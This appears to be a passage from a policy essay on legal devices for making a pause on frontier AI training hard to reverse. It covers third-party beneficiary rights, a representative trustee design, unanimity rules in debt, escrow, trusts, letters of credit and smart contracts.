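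A supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said that the design was experimental and that it therefore wanted a way to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. This is a reasonable precaution against trustees who behave badly, but it would also let a large enough majority of investors remove trustees who were doing their job.

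Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus gives most outside investors less influence. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while partners such as Google and Amazon hold shares that normally carry no vote. In Thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the power to override it has moved towards people inside the company.

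The Trust's shares could also cease to exist. Anthropic says this provision is meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose by balancing shareholders' interests with those of other people, but this would leave them considerable room to decide that training should continue.

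Founders are unlikely to want exactly what ordinary shareholders want. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This reduces what they would personally gain from resuming work. But the charities would gain if the share price rose, so founders who care about them could still have a reason to resume.

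### Whether principle or reputation would make an investor refuse

An investor might refuse a release because it wants to be known for enforcing its contracts. Developers that wanted credible pauses might then pay it to hold their bonds. But this reputation would have to be worth more than the investor would gain from a release. At a discount rate of 10%, an investor that gave up $7 billion today by refusing would need an extra $700 million a year in fees, indefinitely, to break even. Only a few developers train frontier models, so fees on that scale seem unlikely.

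The loan market suggests that a reputation for flexibility may be more valuable than one for strictness. If Roberts is right that companies accept strict terms because they can renegotiate them, a lender known for refusing every request would lose customers. Roberts and Sufi found that only about 11% of renegotiations brought in a new lead lender, so lenders who agree to changes usually keep the relationship. A developer choosing a bond holder might prefer one with a record of agreeing to changes.

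A mission-driven investor could refuse to sell its consent because it cares about the people a dangerous model might harm. In the $1.4 trillion example, it would turn down every price the developer could afford only if it valued the pause at more than $70 billion. That valuation could be reasonable if the possible harm is much larger. But a charitable foundation offered $30 billion would have to decide whether the pause did more good than the money could. A fund manager would find it even harder to refuse, since it has a duty to manage its clients' money in their interest.

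Anthropic's public investors bought shares knowing that the company might put safety ahead of profit, since the prospectus warned that it might delay or abandon opportunities in pursuit of its mission. The shares rose after Anthropic announced its training delay. This shows that investors will tolerate caution when the company's leaders choose it, but not that they would insist on caution after the leaders changed their minds. Thezvi points out that the same prospectus describes using AI to improve AI as essential to keeping up with rivals, so investors also had reason to expect rapid progress.

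OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The directors had the legal power to do so and no duty to increase profits for shareholders. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom had a financial stake in the company, campaigned for his return. He was back within five days, and two of the three remaining directors who had dismissed him resigned.

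The board's defeat doesn't prove that a principled holder would always give in, because the dispute wasn't about a pause and the board had explained its decision poorly. A holder outside the company would also be less vulnerable to the staff's threats to leave. But it might still depend on the same investors for funding or future business, and they could press it to grant a release even if the contract gave them no say.

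## Third parties whose consent is needed

If a government and a developer can always agree to lift a pause, an obvious remedy is to require a third party's consent as well. Even courts that won't let two parties ban future changes to their contract will let them make those changes subject to a third party's consent. How well this protects the pause depends on who the third party is and what it would accept in return for consenting.

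### When an outsider's right is secure

Under American law, the two parties to a contract can by default change or cancel a promise to a third-party beneficiary without its consent. Under section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, they lose that power once the beneficiary relies on the promise to a significant degree, sues to enforce it, or agrees to it at the request of one of the parties.

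The facts of the Illinois Supreme Court's *Olson v. Etheridge* (1997) show how a beneficiary can lose out. Four people sold a tractor dealership on credit. One buyer later sold half his shares to a newcomer, who promised to take over half of that buyer's debt to the sellers. The newcomer then paid about $83,000 to a bank to which the buyer also owed money, and the bank treated the newcomer's debt as settled. Under an Illinois rule from 1884, the sellers' right became secure as soon as the two men signed. The court replaced that rule with section 311, which most states already followed, and sent the case back to the lower court.

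Under the default rule, the government and the developer could cancel the right of a charity named in the June pause contract before the charity learned of it. But section 311 also allows the parties to make the right irrevocable from the start. As Davis notes, the official comment on the section describes such terms as unusual and often unwise when the beneficiary doesn't yet know of the promise, but it requires no special formalities for them.

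Neither a waiver by the holder nor an agreement between the two parties can end an irrevocable right under section 311. The right can end with the beneficiary's consent, because the parties can't stop the beneficiary from joining them in a later change. Lifting the pause therefore requires three parties to agree instead of two.

English law is similar. The UK's *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term is meant to benefit the outsider and the parties didn't intend otherwise. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description, but the outsider need not exist yet, so a pause contract could name a safety institute that hasn't been founded. The outsider has the same remedies as a party, so it might ask a court to order the developer to stop training as well as to pay damages.

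Section 2 of the Act requires the outsider's consent once the outsider has told the developer that it accepts the term. Consent is also required if the outsider has relied on the term and the developer knows this or should have foreseen it. The contract can set different conditions, such as requiring consent from the first day or never requiring it.

Two details of the Act could weaken a pause. A court can dispense with the consent of someone who can't be found or lacks the mental capacity to give it, so missing beneficiaries wouldn't necessarily block a release. Section 2 also restricts only changes made by agreement. The government's explanatory notes, *Section 2: Variation and rescission of contract*, give the example of a construction contract that lets one party alter the work. Using that power doesn't change the contract itself. A pause contract that let the government adjust the safety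 tests might therefore let it end the pause without the third party's consent.

Third, the Act generally lets the developer raise against the outsider any defence arising from the contract that it could have raised against the holder. A developer might argue that the holder's waiver was such a defence. The contract can exclude particular defences, so a careful drafter would exclude this one.

### Contracts with the government

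American courts are less willing to let outsiders enforce contracts with the government. Almost every government contract is meant to benefit the public, and if every member of the public could sue, a company could face millions of claims. Under section 313 of the Restatement, a company serving the public under a government contract therefore isn't liable to individual members of the public for harm caused by its performance or breach, unless the contract provides for it or the government would itself be liable to them. In H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co. (1928), a warehouse burned down after a water company failed to keep up the pressure it had promised a city. New York's highest court held that the warehouse's owner could not sue the water company.

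The U.S. Supreme Court's *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011) shows that even naming a contract's beneficiaries may not be enough to let them enforce it. Drug manufacturers had agreed with the federal health department to cap their prices for clinics serving the poor, and the agreements named these clinics as recipients of the discounts. Santa Clara County, which ran several of the clinics, sued nine manufacturers for overcharging. One official report had estimated that clinics overpaid by $3.9 million in one month.

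The county lost. The agreements were standard forms that repeated what a statute already required, and Congress had not given clinics the right to sue under the statute, so the Court held that they couldn't sue under the agreements instead. It also feared that thousands of clinics would bring uncoordinated lawsuits with conflicting results. When Congress learned that enforcement was weak, it had strengthened the department's powers but had not authorized clinics to sue.

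This reasoning would apply most strongly to a pause contract if Congress required pauses by law and the developer merely signed a form accepting them. A named outsider would have a better chance of enforcing a contract that the parties negotiated themselves and that expressly gave the outsider that right. But the Court left open whether a federal agency may authorise outsiders to enforce its contracts. It would be safest for Congress to grant agencies that power by statute.

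An outsider with a valid right could sue the developer for the money it was owed, without asking a court to direct the government. That would be an advantage over ordinary citizens, who can rarely make the executive enforce the law. The developer might still have a defence if the government had ordered it to resume under the Defense Production Act.

### Who could hold the right

A charity concerned with AI safety seems a good choice because it might refuse consent when lifting the pause would be dangerous, even if the government wanted to lift it. But it would need enough money to fight a developer, and perhaps the government, in court. Its donors could also put pressure on it, so a charity that depends on money from the technology industry might be a poor choice.

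A rival developer has the money and a strong commercial reason to object. If the rival would lose $10 billion when the paused developer resumed, it would refuse to consent for less, and that is more than the $9 billion joint gain in the June example. Antitrust law is one obstacle to this arrangement. The rival might also be under a pause, with the first developer holding the right to object. The two could then release each other without payment.

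In professional sport, competitors have some control over each other's contracts. According to Davis, the National Basketball Association's 1999 agreement with its players' union barred teams and players from renegotiating contracts between March and June each year, and from ever renegotiating a salary downwards. The National Hockey League's 2005 agreement appears to have banned renegotiation altogether. Davis thinks many of the basketball rules protect the league's salary caps. If so, teams have a reason to enforce the rules against each other, because a team that evades the cap can outbid the others for players. Similarly, developers all paused under one agreement would each have a reason to object if another resumed alone, but not necessarily if they all resumed together.

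A foreign state might have the strongest reason to object, particularly if it had paused its own developers in return. But a government worried about that state would be reluctant to give it a veto over a domestic company. American courts hear claims only from foreign governments that the United States recognises and is at peace with, so the state might be unable to enforce its veto in a crisis, when it would matter most. Two states could also agree to resume together, just as two developers could.

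The holder could instead promise every paused developer that if it released one, it would release them all on the same terms. Davis discusses such "most favoured nation" clauses in ordinary trade, where they make a concession to one customer expensive because every other customer gets it too. In a pause, the clause would reduce what a developer gained from a release, since its competitors would resume at the same time. But a government that wanted its whole national industry to race a rival state would willingly release everyone.

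### Attorneys general as guardians of the public

The public can't negotiate or sue as a body, but a state's attorney general can act for it. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring is the closest example in AI. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity".

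OpenAI first proposed to end its non-profit parent's control of the business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, it agreed to keep the non-profit in control, with the sole power to appoint the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit's safety committee can halt the launch of a model even when the model's risk falls below OpenAI's own thresholds. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but may observe all its meetings.

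The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds some means of enforcement. OpenAI's non-profit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or in who controls it, a serious reduction in the non-profit's rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the non-profit's expense, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

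But OpenAI forfeits no fixed sum if it breaks these terms, and the memorandum doesn't expressly let the attorney general veto the changes. The memorandum gives a public official a role in decisions about OpenAI's structure, but it applies only to its two parties, who can end it at any time by agreeing in writing, without anyone else's consent.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen doubts that the non-profit will use its powers. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), he calls its control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business.

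An attorney general would still have some strengths as the third party whose consent is needed to lift a pause. The attorneys general of Delaware and California are elected and don't answer to the President, so one who wanted training to resume couldn't order them to consent. A company also can't lawfully pay them to agree, but it can offer concessions. In OpenAI's case, both offices eventually accepted a revised plan in return for commitments, and an attorney general might treat a request to lift a pause the same way.

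The state may also gain from letting the work continue. California's memorandum credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits to the state. It also commits the company to keeping its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties. An official acting for all of humanity in a dispute with such a company would also represent voters who work there.

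Private citizens could step in when an attorney general does nothing, but their right to enforce a charity's duties is limited. American law traditionally leaves enforcement to attorneys general, with exceptions for people such as directors or those with a special interest in the charity. Whether a donor qualifies is often disputed. The question arose when Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it money, sued over its change from a non-profit into a business.

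His case ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its duties. On 18 May 2026, a jury found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, according to Fortune (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, SFist (2026) reports. For the same reason, the jury also rejected his claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI abandon its mission. An antitrust part of the case was still undecided.

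Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The verdict therefore gives little guidance on how far a donor can enforce a charity's promises. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, an article from the University of Western Australia, argues that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce them. A pause contract could avoid part of this difficulty by naming who may sue and requiring the parties to tell those people promptly about any proposed release.

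### Buying off one outsider

Even a secure right may not protect the pause, because the holder may want to sell that right. Suppose the June contract requires the developer to pay a charity $20 billion if it and the government lift the pause. Their joint gain from lifting it is only $9 billion, so they would leave it in place and the charity would receive nothing. If they instead offered the charity $3 billion to give up its right to the $20 billion, the charity would be better off, and the government and developer would still have $6 billion to share.

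Davis traces the idea of using an outsider in this way to Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), by Oliver Hart and John Moore, discusses how the outsider may collude with the parties. As with the bond, a larger payment wouldn't help, because the charity would otherwise get nothing.

If the outsider would gain *v* from resumption, a release can make all three parties better off when

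*g* + *w* + *v* > 0

An outsider that cares only about money has a *v* of zero, so adding it only changes how many parties share the joint gain. Adding one that would be harmed, and so has a negative *v*, can make the joint gain negative. Suppose the government counts $5 billion of the public harm as its own loss, and the charity counts another $5 billion. Neither loss alone would outweigh the $9 billion, but together they do, so no price would satisfy everyone.

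Schelling also suggested that an outsider might specialise in this role and refuse every offer in order to protect its reputation. But, as with a strict investor, there are probably too few frontier developers to make that reputation worth more than the offer.

### Many outsiders

Buying consent becomes harder if thousands of people each have a veto. Suppose each person independently has a 99.9% chance of agreeing to a proposed release. The table shows the chance that they all agree, each person's equal share of the $9 billion joint gain, and each person's share of a $20 billion claim.

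| People with a veto | Chance that all agree | Share of the joint gain | Share of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | $9 billion | $20 billion |
| 100 | 90% | $90 million | $200 million |
| 1,000 | 37% | $9 million | $20 million |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | $900,000 | $2 million |
| 10 million | practically zero | $900 | $2,000 |

If 10,000 people decide independently and each has a one in a thousand chance of refusing, the chance that all of them agree is about 5 in 100,000. This result depends heavily on those assumptions. If only one in 100,000 refused, the chance would be about 90%. It would also rise if people followed a trusted leader's advice or copied their neighbours. An offer of several hundred thousand dollars each would persuade many undecided people.

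The cost of contacting people and drawing up agreements gives less protection than one might expect. With 10,000 people, it would have to reach $900,000 a person to use up the $9 billion. At a more realistic $100 a person, the contract would need 90 million people.

Strategic refusal is a greater obstacle. Suppose the developer and the government offer each of the 10,000 people $450,000, which would cost $4.5 billion and leave the pair with the other $4.5 billion. Someone who expects everyone else to accept can refuse and then demand part of what remains. If many people reason this way, the offer fails. Davis points out that the tactic depends on people expecting a better offer later. If the pair could convince them that the first offer was final, they would gain nothing by refusing.

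Majority voting removes most of this protection. If the contract let two-thirds of the 10,000 approve a release, nobody could hold out for more, because no single vote would be essential. Even if each person had a 30% chance of voting no, the release would almost certainly pass. The pair might also pay only those who voted yes. At $100,000 each, 7,000 votes would cost $700 million, a small part of the joint gain.

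The right is also harder to enforce when many people hold it. With 10 million beneficiaries, each would have a claim of $2,000, too little to justify suing a developer. Each would also prefer to let someone else sue first and learn from the result. They could join in a class action, where a few people sue on behalf of everyone, but the lawyers and lead claimants can usually settle for less than the full amount if the court approves. The developer could then negotiate with one set of lawyers instead of 10 million people. Similarly, if an attorney general had power to consent for the public, the developer could negotiate with that official alone.

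### Davis's representative trustee

Davis proposes a solution that he calls the "representative trustee technique". A trustee manages property for the benefit of others and has a legal duty to put their interests first. In his design, a single trustee can sue for a large group, but only the whole group acting together can give up the right. It would work as follows in a pause contract:

1. The developer and the government agree that if they later change the contract, whoever benefits must pay over the value of that benefit.
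2. They give the right to this payment to an intermediary, which transfers it to a trust. The body that created the trust then dissolves, so nobody can obtain its consent to altering the trust.
3. The trustee, ideally a wealthy professional institution, holds the right for a large group, such as every member of a local business association. The members don't have to sign anything.
4. If the contract changes, the trustee sues the party that benefited. It passes part of the money to the other party as a reward for reporting the change.

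In Davis's example, a builder agrees to make a website for $100,000 but later threatens to stop work, and the customer agrees to pay $150,000. Once the website is finished, the customer reports the change and the trustee sues the builder for the extra $50,000. Since the builder can't keep the increase, it has no reason to demand one. If the two had instead replaced an uncertain fee with a fixed one, whichever party gained from the change would have had to pay the difference to the trustee. In both cases, a party can lose from the change but can't gain from it.

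In the June case, if the government waives the pause without charge, the developer gains $8 billion from resuming but owes it all to the trust, so it has no financial reason to resume. If the developer also pays the government $3.5 billion for its consent, Davis's basic version lets the trustee also claim that payment from the government. In a more flexible version, the trustee claims only each side's net gain.

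### Why the trustee can't settle

The trustee in this design can sue the developer but has no power to settle. If the developer offered $1 billion to end an $8 billion claim, accepting would be a breach of trust. The trustee would have to compensate the beneficiaries for their loss and hand over any payment it received. The developer couldn't rely on the settlement either, because it helped design the trust and would know that the trustee had no right to agree.

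If a trustee fails to sue, any single beneficiary can bring a claim against it on behalf of the whole group or ask a court to replace it. Giving up the claim, however, requires everyone's consent.

The developer might approach the beneficiaries privately and offer to go ahead with the release if they promise to return part of their payments. They would gain by accepting, since they receive nothing without a release. Davis would prevent this by making their interests non-transferable. The trust could also keep their names secret, or let the trustee decide how much each person receives, so that nobody has much to sell.

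Courts can sometimes alter a trust without everyone's consent, particularly when circumstances arise that its creators didn't foresee. Davis thinks this would reassure parties who fear being trapped. But it could also weaken a pause contract, since a developer might describe a rival country's progress as unforeseen. The trust document should therefore state that the parties expected rivals to advance and wanted the pause to hold anyway. Some US states give courts more freedom to alter trusts than others. Davis suggests Delaware, whose law on business trusts gives great weight to the terms their creators chose.

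### Objections to the technique

A court might call the trust a sham, set up only to avoid the rule that parties can't ban later changes to their contract. Davis replies that the rule stops two parties from destroying their own power to make a new contract, but lets them give an outsider a say, which section 311 expressly allows. Under his trust, the developer and the government can still validly change the contract, but they lose whatever they gain from the change.

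American and English law allow a beneficiary, such as the trust, to enforce a valid contract without giving anything in return for the promise. Contracts normally need an exchange, which lawyers call consideration, and the developer and the government provide it by exchanging promises with each other. Davis also expects the payment to comply with the rule against penalties because it roughly equals what the other party gave up, although a flat $20 billion might violate the rule.

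The technique would be harder to apply to a pause, because a court can easily see that a price rose by $50,000 but would struggle to value permission to train an AI model. If the court valued the developer's $8 billion gain at only $5 billion, the developer would keep $3 billion and have reason to resume training.

The reward for reporting a change may also fail. Davis assumes that one party ends up worse off and wants its old terms back, but if both sides want a release, they might not regret it. A reward of 10% would give the government $800 million for reporting the developer, but a government that wanted the model finished would be unlikely to claim it. An investor would be more tempted. The developer would then have to worry that the investor might grant a release and later report it, so the technique may work better against investors than governments.

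The most serious gap is that the trustee can't sue if the holder simply doesn't collect the bond, though it can sue if the holder makes a binding promise not to. Davis designed his technique to deter legally enforceable changes to a contract, and a government that ignored a breach wouldn't be making one.

The parties could close this gap by making the trust the holder of the bond, which goes beyond Davis's proposal. The developer would then owe the trust $20 billion if it kept training after the laboratory certified a failure, whatever the government did or didn't do. The trustee would still need proof that training had continued, and the government could override the trust by passing a law.

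Unanimous consent would be just as hard to obtain if the pause was a mistake. If the laboratory later found an error in its test, all 10,000 beneficiaries would still have to agree to a release unless the contract had provided for such errors.

When Davis wrote in 2006, he knew of nobody who had used his technique. He had presented the idea to academics and some senior lawyers, and had asked a small group of experienced corporate lawyers in New York whether they had seen contracts designed to prevent joint changes. The closest practice he describes is in Canada, where companies often sell assets to a trust that raises the money from investors. Under Canadian law, the beneficiaries of a trust can end it if they all agree, which would upset the investors' plans. Lawyers therefore name as beneficiaries a large group with almost no financial interest in the trust, such as the members of the United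 Way of Greater Toronto, a charity that funds about 200 organisations.

Lawyers already use the technique's main parts, so Davis doubts that companies avoid it out of ignorance. Davis takes their avoidance as further evidence of low demand for unchangeable contracts. The Canadian trusts show that naming a large group of passive beneficiaries is practical, but those beneficiaries have never had to resist an offer of billions of dollars.

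### Unanimity in corporate debt

Companies have much more experience with unanimous consent in their debt securities, which thousands of investors may own. Section 316(b) of the Trust Indenture Act of 1939 protects each investor's right to receive principal and interest when due, and to sue for payment. A majority can't vote to take this right from an investor who refuses to give it up. Congress was concerned that insiders might buy a majority of a company's debt and use their votes to cheat the other investors.

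Borrowers in trouble have found several ways round the rule. One is the exit consent, in which the company offers to swap its old debt securities for new ones. Investors who accept must first vote to strip the old securities of protections that a majority can remove, such as limits on further borrowing. Those who refuse keep their right to payment but own a much less attractive investment. A Delaware court allowed such an offer in Katz v. Oak Industries (1986).

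The beneficiaries of a pause contract could face similar pressure. Suppose no beneficiary could lose a share of the bond without consenting, but a majority could change the testing laboratory or the rules of evidence. The developer could pay those who accepted its offer to vote for a laboratory that would never certify a failure. The others would keep their right to the bond but could never use it. A unanimity rule would therefore have to cover every term the claim depended on.

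Education Management Corporation, which ran for-profit colleges, went further in 2014. Under its plan, lenders with first claim on its assets would seize them and sell them to a new subsidiary. Investors who accepted the plan would receive a stake in the reorganised business. Those who refused would keep their claims against a company with almost nothing left. One investor, Marblegate, argued that this destroyed its right to payment in practice. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against Marblegate, two to one, holding that section 316(b) prohibits only changes to the core payment terms.

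A paused developer might try to avoid needing the beneficiaries' consent by moving its staff, chips and half-trained model to a new company that had never signed the pause contract. Even if every beneficiary refused to consent, they could be left with a $20 billion claim against a company with no assets. To prevent this, the contract would have to bind any company that took over the work, and the parties would have to set aside money to cover the claim before the pause began.

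Bankruptcy also allows a company to change debt terms that would otherwise need unanimous consent, as Davis notes. A class of creditors can accept a reorganisation plan if more than half of those voting, with at least two-thirds of the money owed, are in favour. If a developer went bankrupt, a single vote might therefore replace 10,000 separate vetoes.

National governments can't use bankruptcy law, so unanimous consent was a more serious obstacle for them. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, about 93% of its investors eventually accepted new securities worth much less than the old ones. Some investment funds refused and sued, and in 2016 Argentina agreed to pay four of them about $4.65 billion. The funds showed that a determined minority can resist pressure for more than a decade, but they were hoping to be paid and settled when the offer was high enough.

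Since 2003, most governments borrowing under New York law have allowed a large majority of investors, often 75%, to change the payment terms for everyone. Borrowers and lenders moved away from requiring unanimity after seeing that it could block deals. They had good reason, since a country that can't reduce its debts may harm both its creditors and its citizens. A developer and a government negotiating a pause contract might make the same choice for their own convenience, and the people the pause protects would have no vote on it.

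## Escrow and automatic forfeiture

Even if thousands of people must consent, the developer and the holder can still try to persuade them. The two could instead give up control of the bond in January, so that it goes to a recipient automatically if the laboratory certifies a breach. Several legal and technical devices seem to offer this, but somebody can still stop the payment in each of them.

### Escrow agents

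In an ordinary commercial escrow, a bank or similar agent holds the money and pays it out on joint instructions from the parties, or on a final order from a court or arbitrator. This works well when the parties disagree, because neither can take the money alone. But if a government and a developer both want the work to resume, they can sign a joint instruction, and the agent will return the $20 billion.

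The parties could leave joint instructions out of the escrow agreement and have the agent act only on a third party's certificate. The United States and Iran did this in January 1981 to end the hostage crisis. The United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account that Algeria's central bank controlled at the Bank of England. The money left the account once Algeria certified that the 52 hostages were out of Iran.

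That escrow had to last only a day or two, and the states involved wanted opposite things. A pause might last for years, and the parties to an escrow agreement can amend it. Unless an outsider has a right to object, the government and the developer can restore the joint instruction whenever they like.

### Trusts

A trust is harder to undo, because the trustee can't simply follow the parties' instructions. But people can sometimes end even an irrevocable trust. Most American states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law. Section 411 of the code lets the creator of a non-charitable trust end it if all the beneficiaries consent, even if this defeats one of the trust's main purposes. They can do so over the trustee's objection, according to the official comment in the Kansas Judicial Council's annotated copy.

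Suppose a developer puts $20 billion in a trust that will return the money if the developer stays paused and pay it to a charity otherwise. The developer is both the creator and a beneficiary, so it needs only the charity's agreement to end the trust, and it could buy that agreement as cheaply as any other single outsider's. Section 411 doesn't apply to charitable trusts, but a trust that may return all its money to a company probably isn't charitable.

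On the statutes' wording alone, a drafter who wanted the pause to last would prefer Illinois to West Virginia or Maine. The West Virginia Legislature's *§44D-4-411* requires a court to approve a change to the trust if it finds that everyone has consented. The Maine Legislature's *§411* also requires the court to find that the change is in the beneficiaries' best interests, but a charity that would otherwise get nothing could easily show this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Sec. 411* requires the court to consider whether the trust still serves a material purpose.

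Davis's idea of dissolving the body that created the trust also helps. With no creator left to consent to ending the trust, the beneficiaries must persuade a court that no material purpose requires it to continue.

A court can also approve a change that some beneficiaries oppose if it adequately protects their interests, for example by paying them what those interests are worth. So 10,000 separate vetoes could offer less protection than they seem to. If a beneficiary would receive $2 million after a breach, and the court put the chance of a breach at 1%, it might value that beneficiary's interest at only $20,000.

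The parties might set up a trust without beneficiaries. Section 409 of the code allows a trust for a purpose, typically for up to 21 years, with a named person to enforce it. But the code gives that person a beneficiary's power to consent to changes, so the developer would again need to persuade only one person.

English law has a similar rule, from Saunders v Vautier (1841). A will had left East India Company stock in trust for a boy until he was 25, and the court let him take it at 21. Later courts extended the rule to let adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to the whole of a trust end it if they all agree. Wilde (2023), in *The nature of Saunders v Vautier applications*, explains that the creator of a trust can't exclude the rule by saying so, but can keep it from ever applying by limiting what the beneficiaries are entitled to.

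Everyone with even a possible future interest must agree to end the trust, so including beneficiaries whom nobody can yet identify could make it harder to end. However, the Variation of Trusts Act 1958 allows a court to consent for them. Wilde argues, against the general view, that courts also have some discretion to refuse when everyone agrees. If he is right, a judge might decline to end a trust that protected the public.

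A charity named in advance could sell its interest, but a charity that the trustees choose only after a breach perhaps could not. In *How far does the rule in Saunders v Vautier apply to charitable trusts?* (2023), Wilde describes a 1936 case in which trustees were to divide a fund among London hospitals at a later date. The judge refused to let the Attorney General claim the income early on behalf of charity in general, because no hospital was yet entitled to anything.

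Wilde thinks this decision may be wrong and that the Attorney General can probably use the rule to speed up a payment to charity. It would be worrying if this power extended to giving up the payment, because the English Attorney General is a government minister and the government may be the holder that wants the pause lifted.

### Letters of credit

A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a named beneficiary who presents certain documents. Under New York's statute, cancelling the letter doesn't affect the rights of a beneficiary who hasn't consented, unless the letter allows this. Many letters also follow UCP 600, a set of rules from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). According to the ICC, these rules can cover standby letters of credit, which typically pay out when someone fails to perform. Under the cancellation rule quoted by Shaffer, the issuing bank, any bank that has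 confirmed the letter, and the beneficiary must all agree.

These rules protect a beneficiary who wants the money. A government that wants the pause lifted can agree to cancel the letter, or let it lapse by never presenting the documents, and the public has no right to object. In New York, a letter with no stated expiry date lasts one year, and one written as perpetual lasts five.

A letter of credit would be more useful if the beneficiary were a trust that had to claim the money. The bank would owe the $20 billion even if the developer had gone bankrupt or moved its staff and chips to a new company. But the letter would have to name the laboratory's certificate as the document that triggers payment. In one dispute, ICC experts disregarded a condition because it didn't require a document, so a letter payable "if training resumes" might not work as its drafter intended.

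### Contracts run by computers

A smart contract is a program that holds assets and pays them out when certain conditions are met. It usually runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly. If a smart contract held the bond, nobody would have to decide to collect it, so the other party couldn't release the developer by failing to enforce the agreement. But the program can't observe whether a developer is training a model, so someone has to report the training.

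In the June case, the laboratory would send the program a signed certificate. If the program let the government and the developer replace the laboratory, they could do so to prevent payment. If it didn't, the bond would depend on a single laboratory that might close or make a mistake. The companies that issue the main dollar-backed digital tokens could also freeze a bond held in them, and a government could order them to do so.

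People can also change the platform on which the program runs. In 2016 investors put about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. That June, an attacker exploited a flaw in the code to move more than $50 million into an account that nobody could withdraw from for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the delay to write new software that moved the money to where investors could reclaim it.

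Most of the people running Ethereum's computers adopted the new software in July. A minority objected and continued the old record as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

Such a reversal is difficult to arrange, so a developer couldn't count on one. Ethereum's users didn't undo the 2025 theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, for example. But the DAO case shows that a payment is final only while enough people keep running the software that made it, and a government would have more ways to pressure them than the DAO's investors had.

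### When automatic payment deters

Suppose the parties overcome these problems, and the developer forfeits the bond automatically if it resumes. The holder can't waive the bond, but the two may still want to resume if enough of the money comes back to them. Let *r* be the share of the bond that returns to the pair. By resuming, they gain *g* + *w*, pay *B*, and get back *rB*. Resuming therefore pays when

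*g* + *w* > *B*(1 − *r*)

The table applies this to the June case, with its joint gain of $9 billion and the larger bond of $20 billion.

| Share of the bond that returns | Net cost of the forfeit | Pair's result from resuming | Bond needed to deter them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 billion | −$11 billion | over $9 billion |
| 25% | $15 billion | −$6 billion | over $12 billion |
| 55% | $9 billion | 0 | over $20 billion |
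| 75% | $5 billion | +$4 billion | over $36 billion |
| 90% | $2 billion | +$7 billion | over $90 billion |
| 100% | 0 | +$9 billion | no bond is large enough |

The last row matches an ordinary release, where the size of the bond makes no difference. In every other row, a larger bond helps because the pair lose part of it to someone else.

The calculation assumes that the developer and the government can share the money that comes back. If the whole bond goes to the treasury, the developer loses $12 billion by resuming, while the government gains $21 billion. The government could then give the developer $16.5 billion in grants or contracts, leaving each of them $4.5 billion ahead. A law against such payments would restore the deterrent only if it also stopped disguised ones.

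Money can also return indirectly. If a charity spent half the bond on research that the government would otherwise have funded, the treasury would save $10 billion, and *r* would be 50%. If an investor were the holder and the developer could deduct the forfeit from its taxable profits, the developer would recover $4.2 billion at the federal tax rate of 21%.

### Who should receive the bond

The treasury, the obvious recipient, is a poor choice if the government wants the work to resume, because *r* is then close to 100%. It would be a better choice if the holder were an investor and the government still supported the pause.

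A charity could keep *r* near zero. But it would receive $20 billion after a breach and nothing if the developer complied, so it might hope for a breach or press the laboratory to certify a doubtful one. Letting trustees choose the charity only after a breach would reduce this temptation and make it harder for the developer to buy anyone off in advance.

A rival developer that stood to receive the forfeited money would watch closely for breaches. But it would also have a strong incentive to make the paused developer look guilty, and it could spend the money on the kind of training the pause was meant to stop. If both companies were American, a government worried about China might see the rival's extra progress as partly making up for the loss.

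Paying a foreign rival would be a much stronger deterrent. If the government thought each dollar paid did a further 50 cents of damage to its position, *r* would be −50%, and resuming would cost the pair $30 billion. It is hard to imagine a government signing such a contract.

Destroying the bond gives no one a reason to want a breach, but the effect depends on what is destroyed. Cancelling $20 billion of US Treasury securities would reduce the government's debt by the same amount, which is equivalent to paying the treasury. Cancelling the developer's own shares would make the remaining shares more valuable, so if the developer's shareholders had put up the cancelled shares, they would recover much of their loss.

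Destroying the chips would be a loss to both parties and would slow the training, but it would be wasteful, and a government that wanted the chips would probably try to prevent it. A charity chosen after the breach therefore seems the most practical recipient, although its independence would depend on the trustees.

### Indemnities

A government that can't release the developer might promise to reimburse it. If the bond goes to an independent charity, reimbursement only shifts the loss from the developer to the government. The developer would need at least $12 billion to resume, so the government would agree only if it valued resumption at more than that. A frightened government might pay, since $12 billion is less than 0.2% of annual US government spending.

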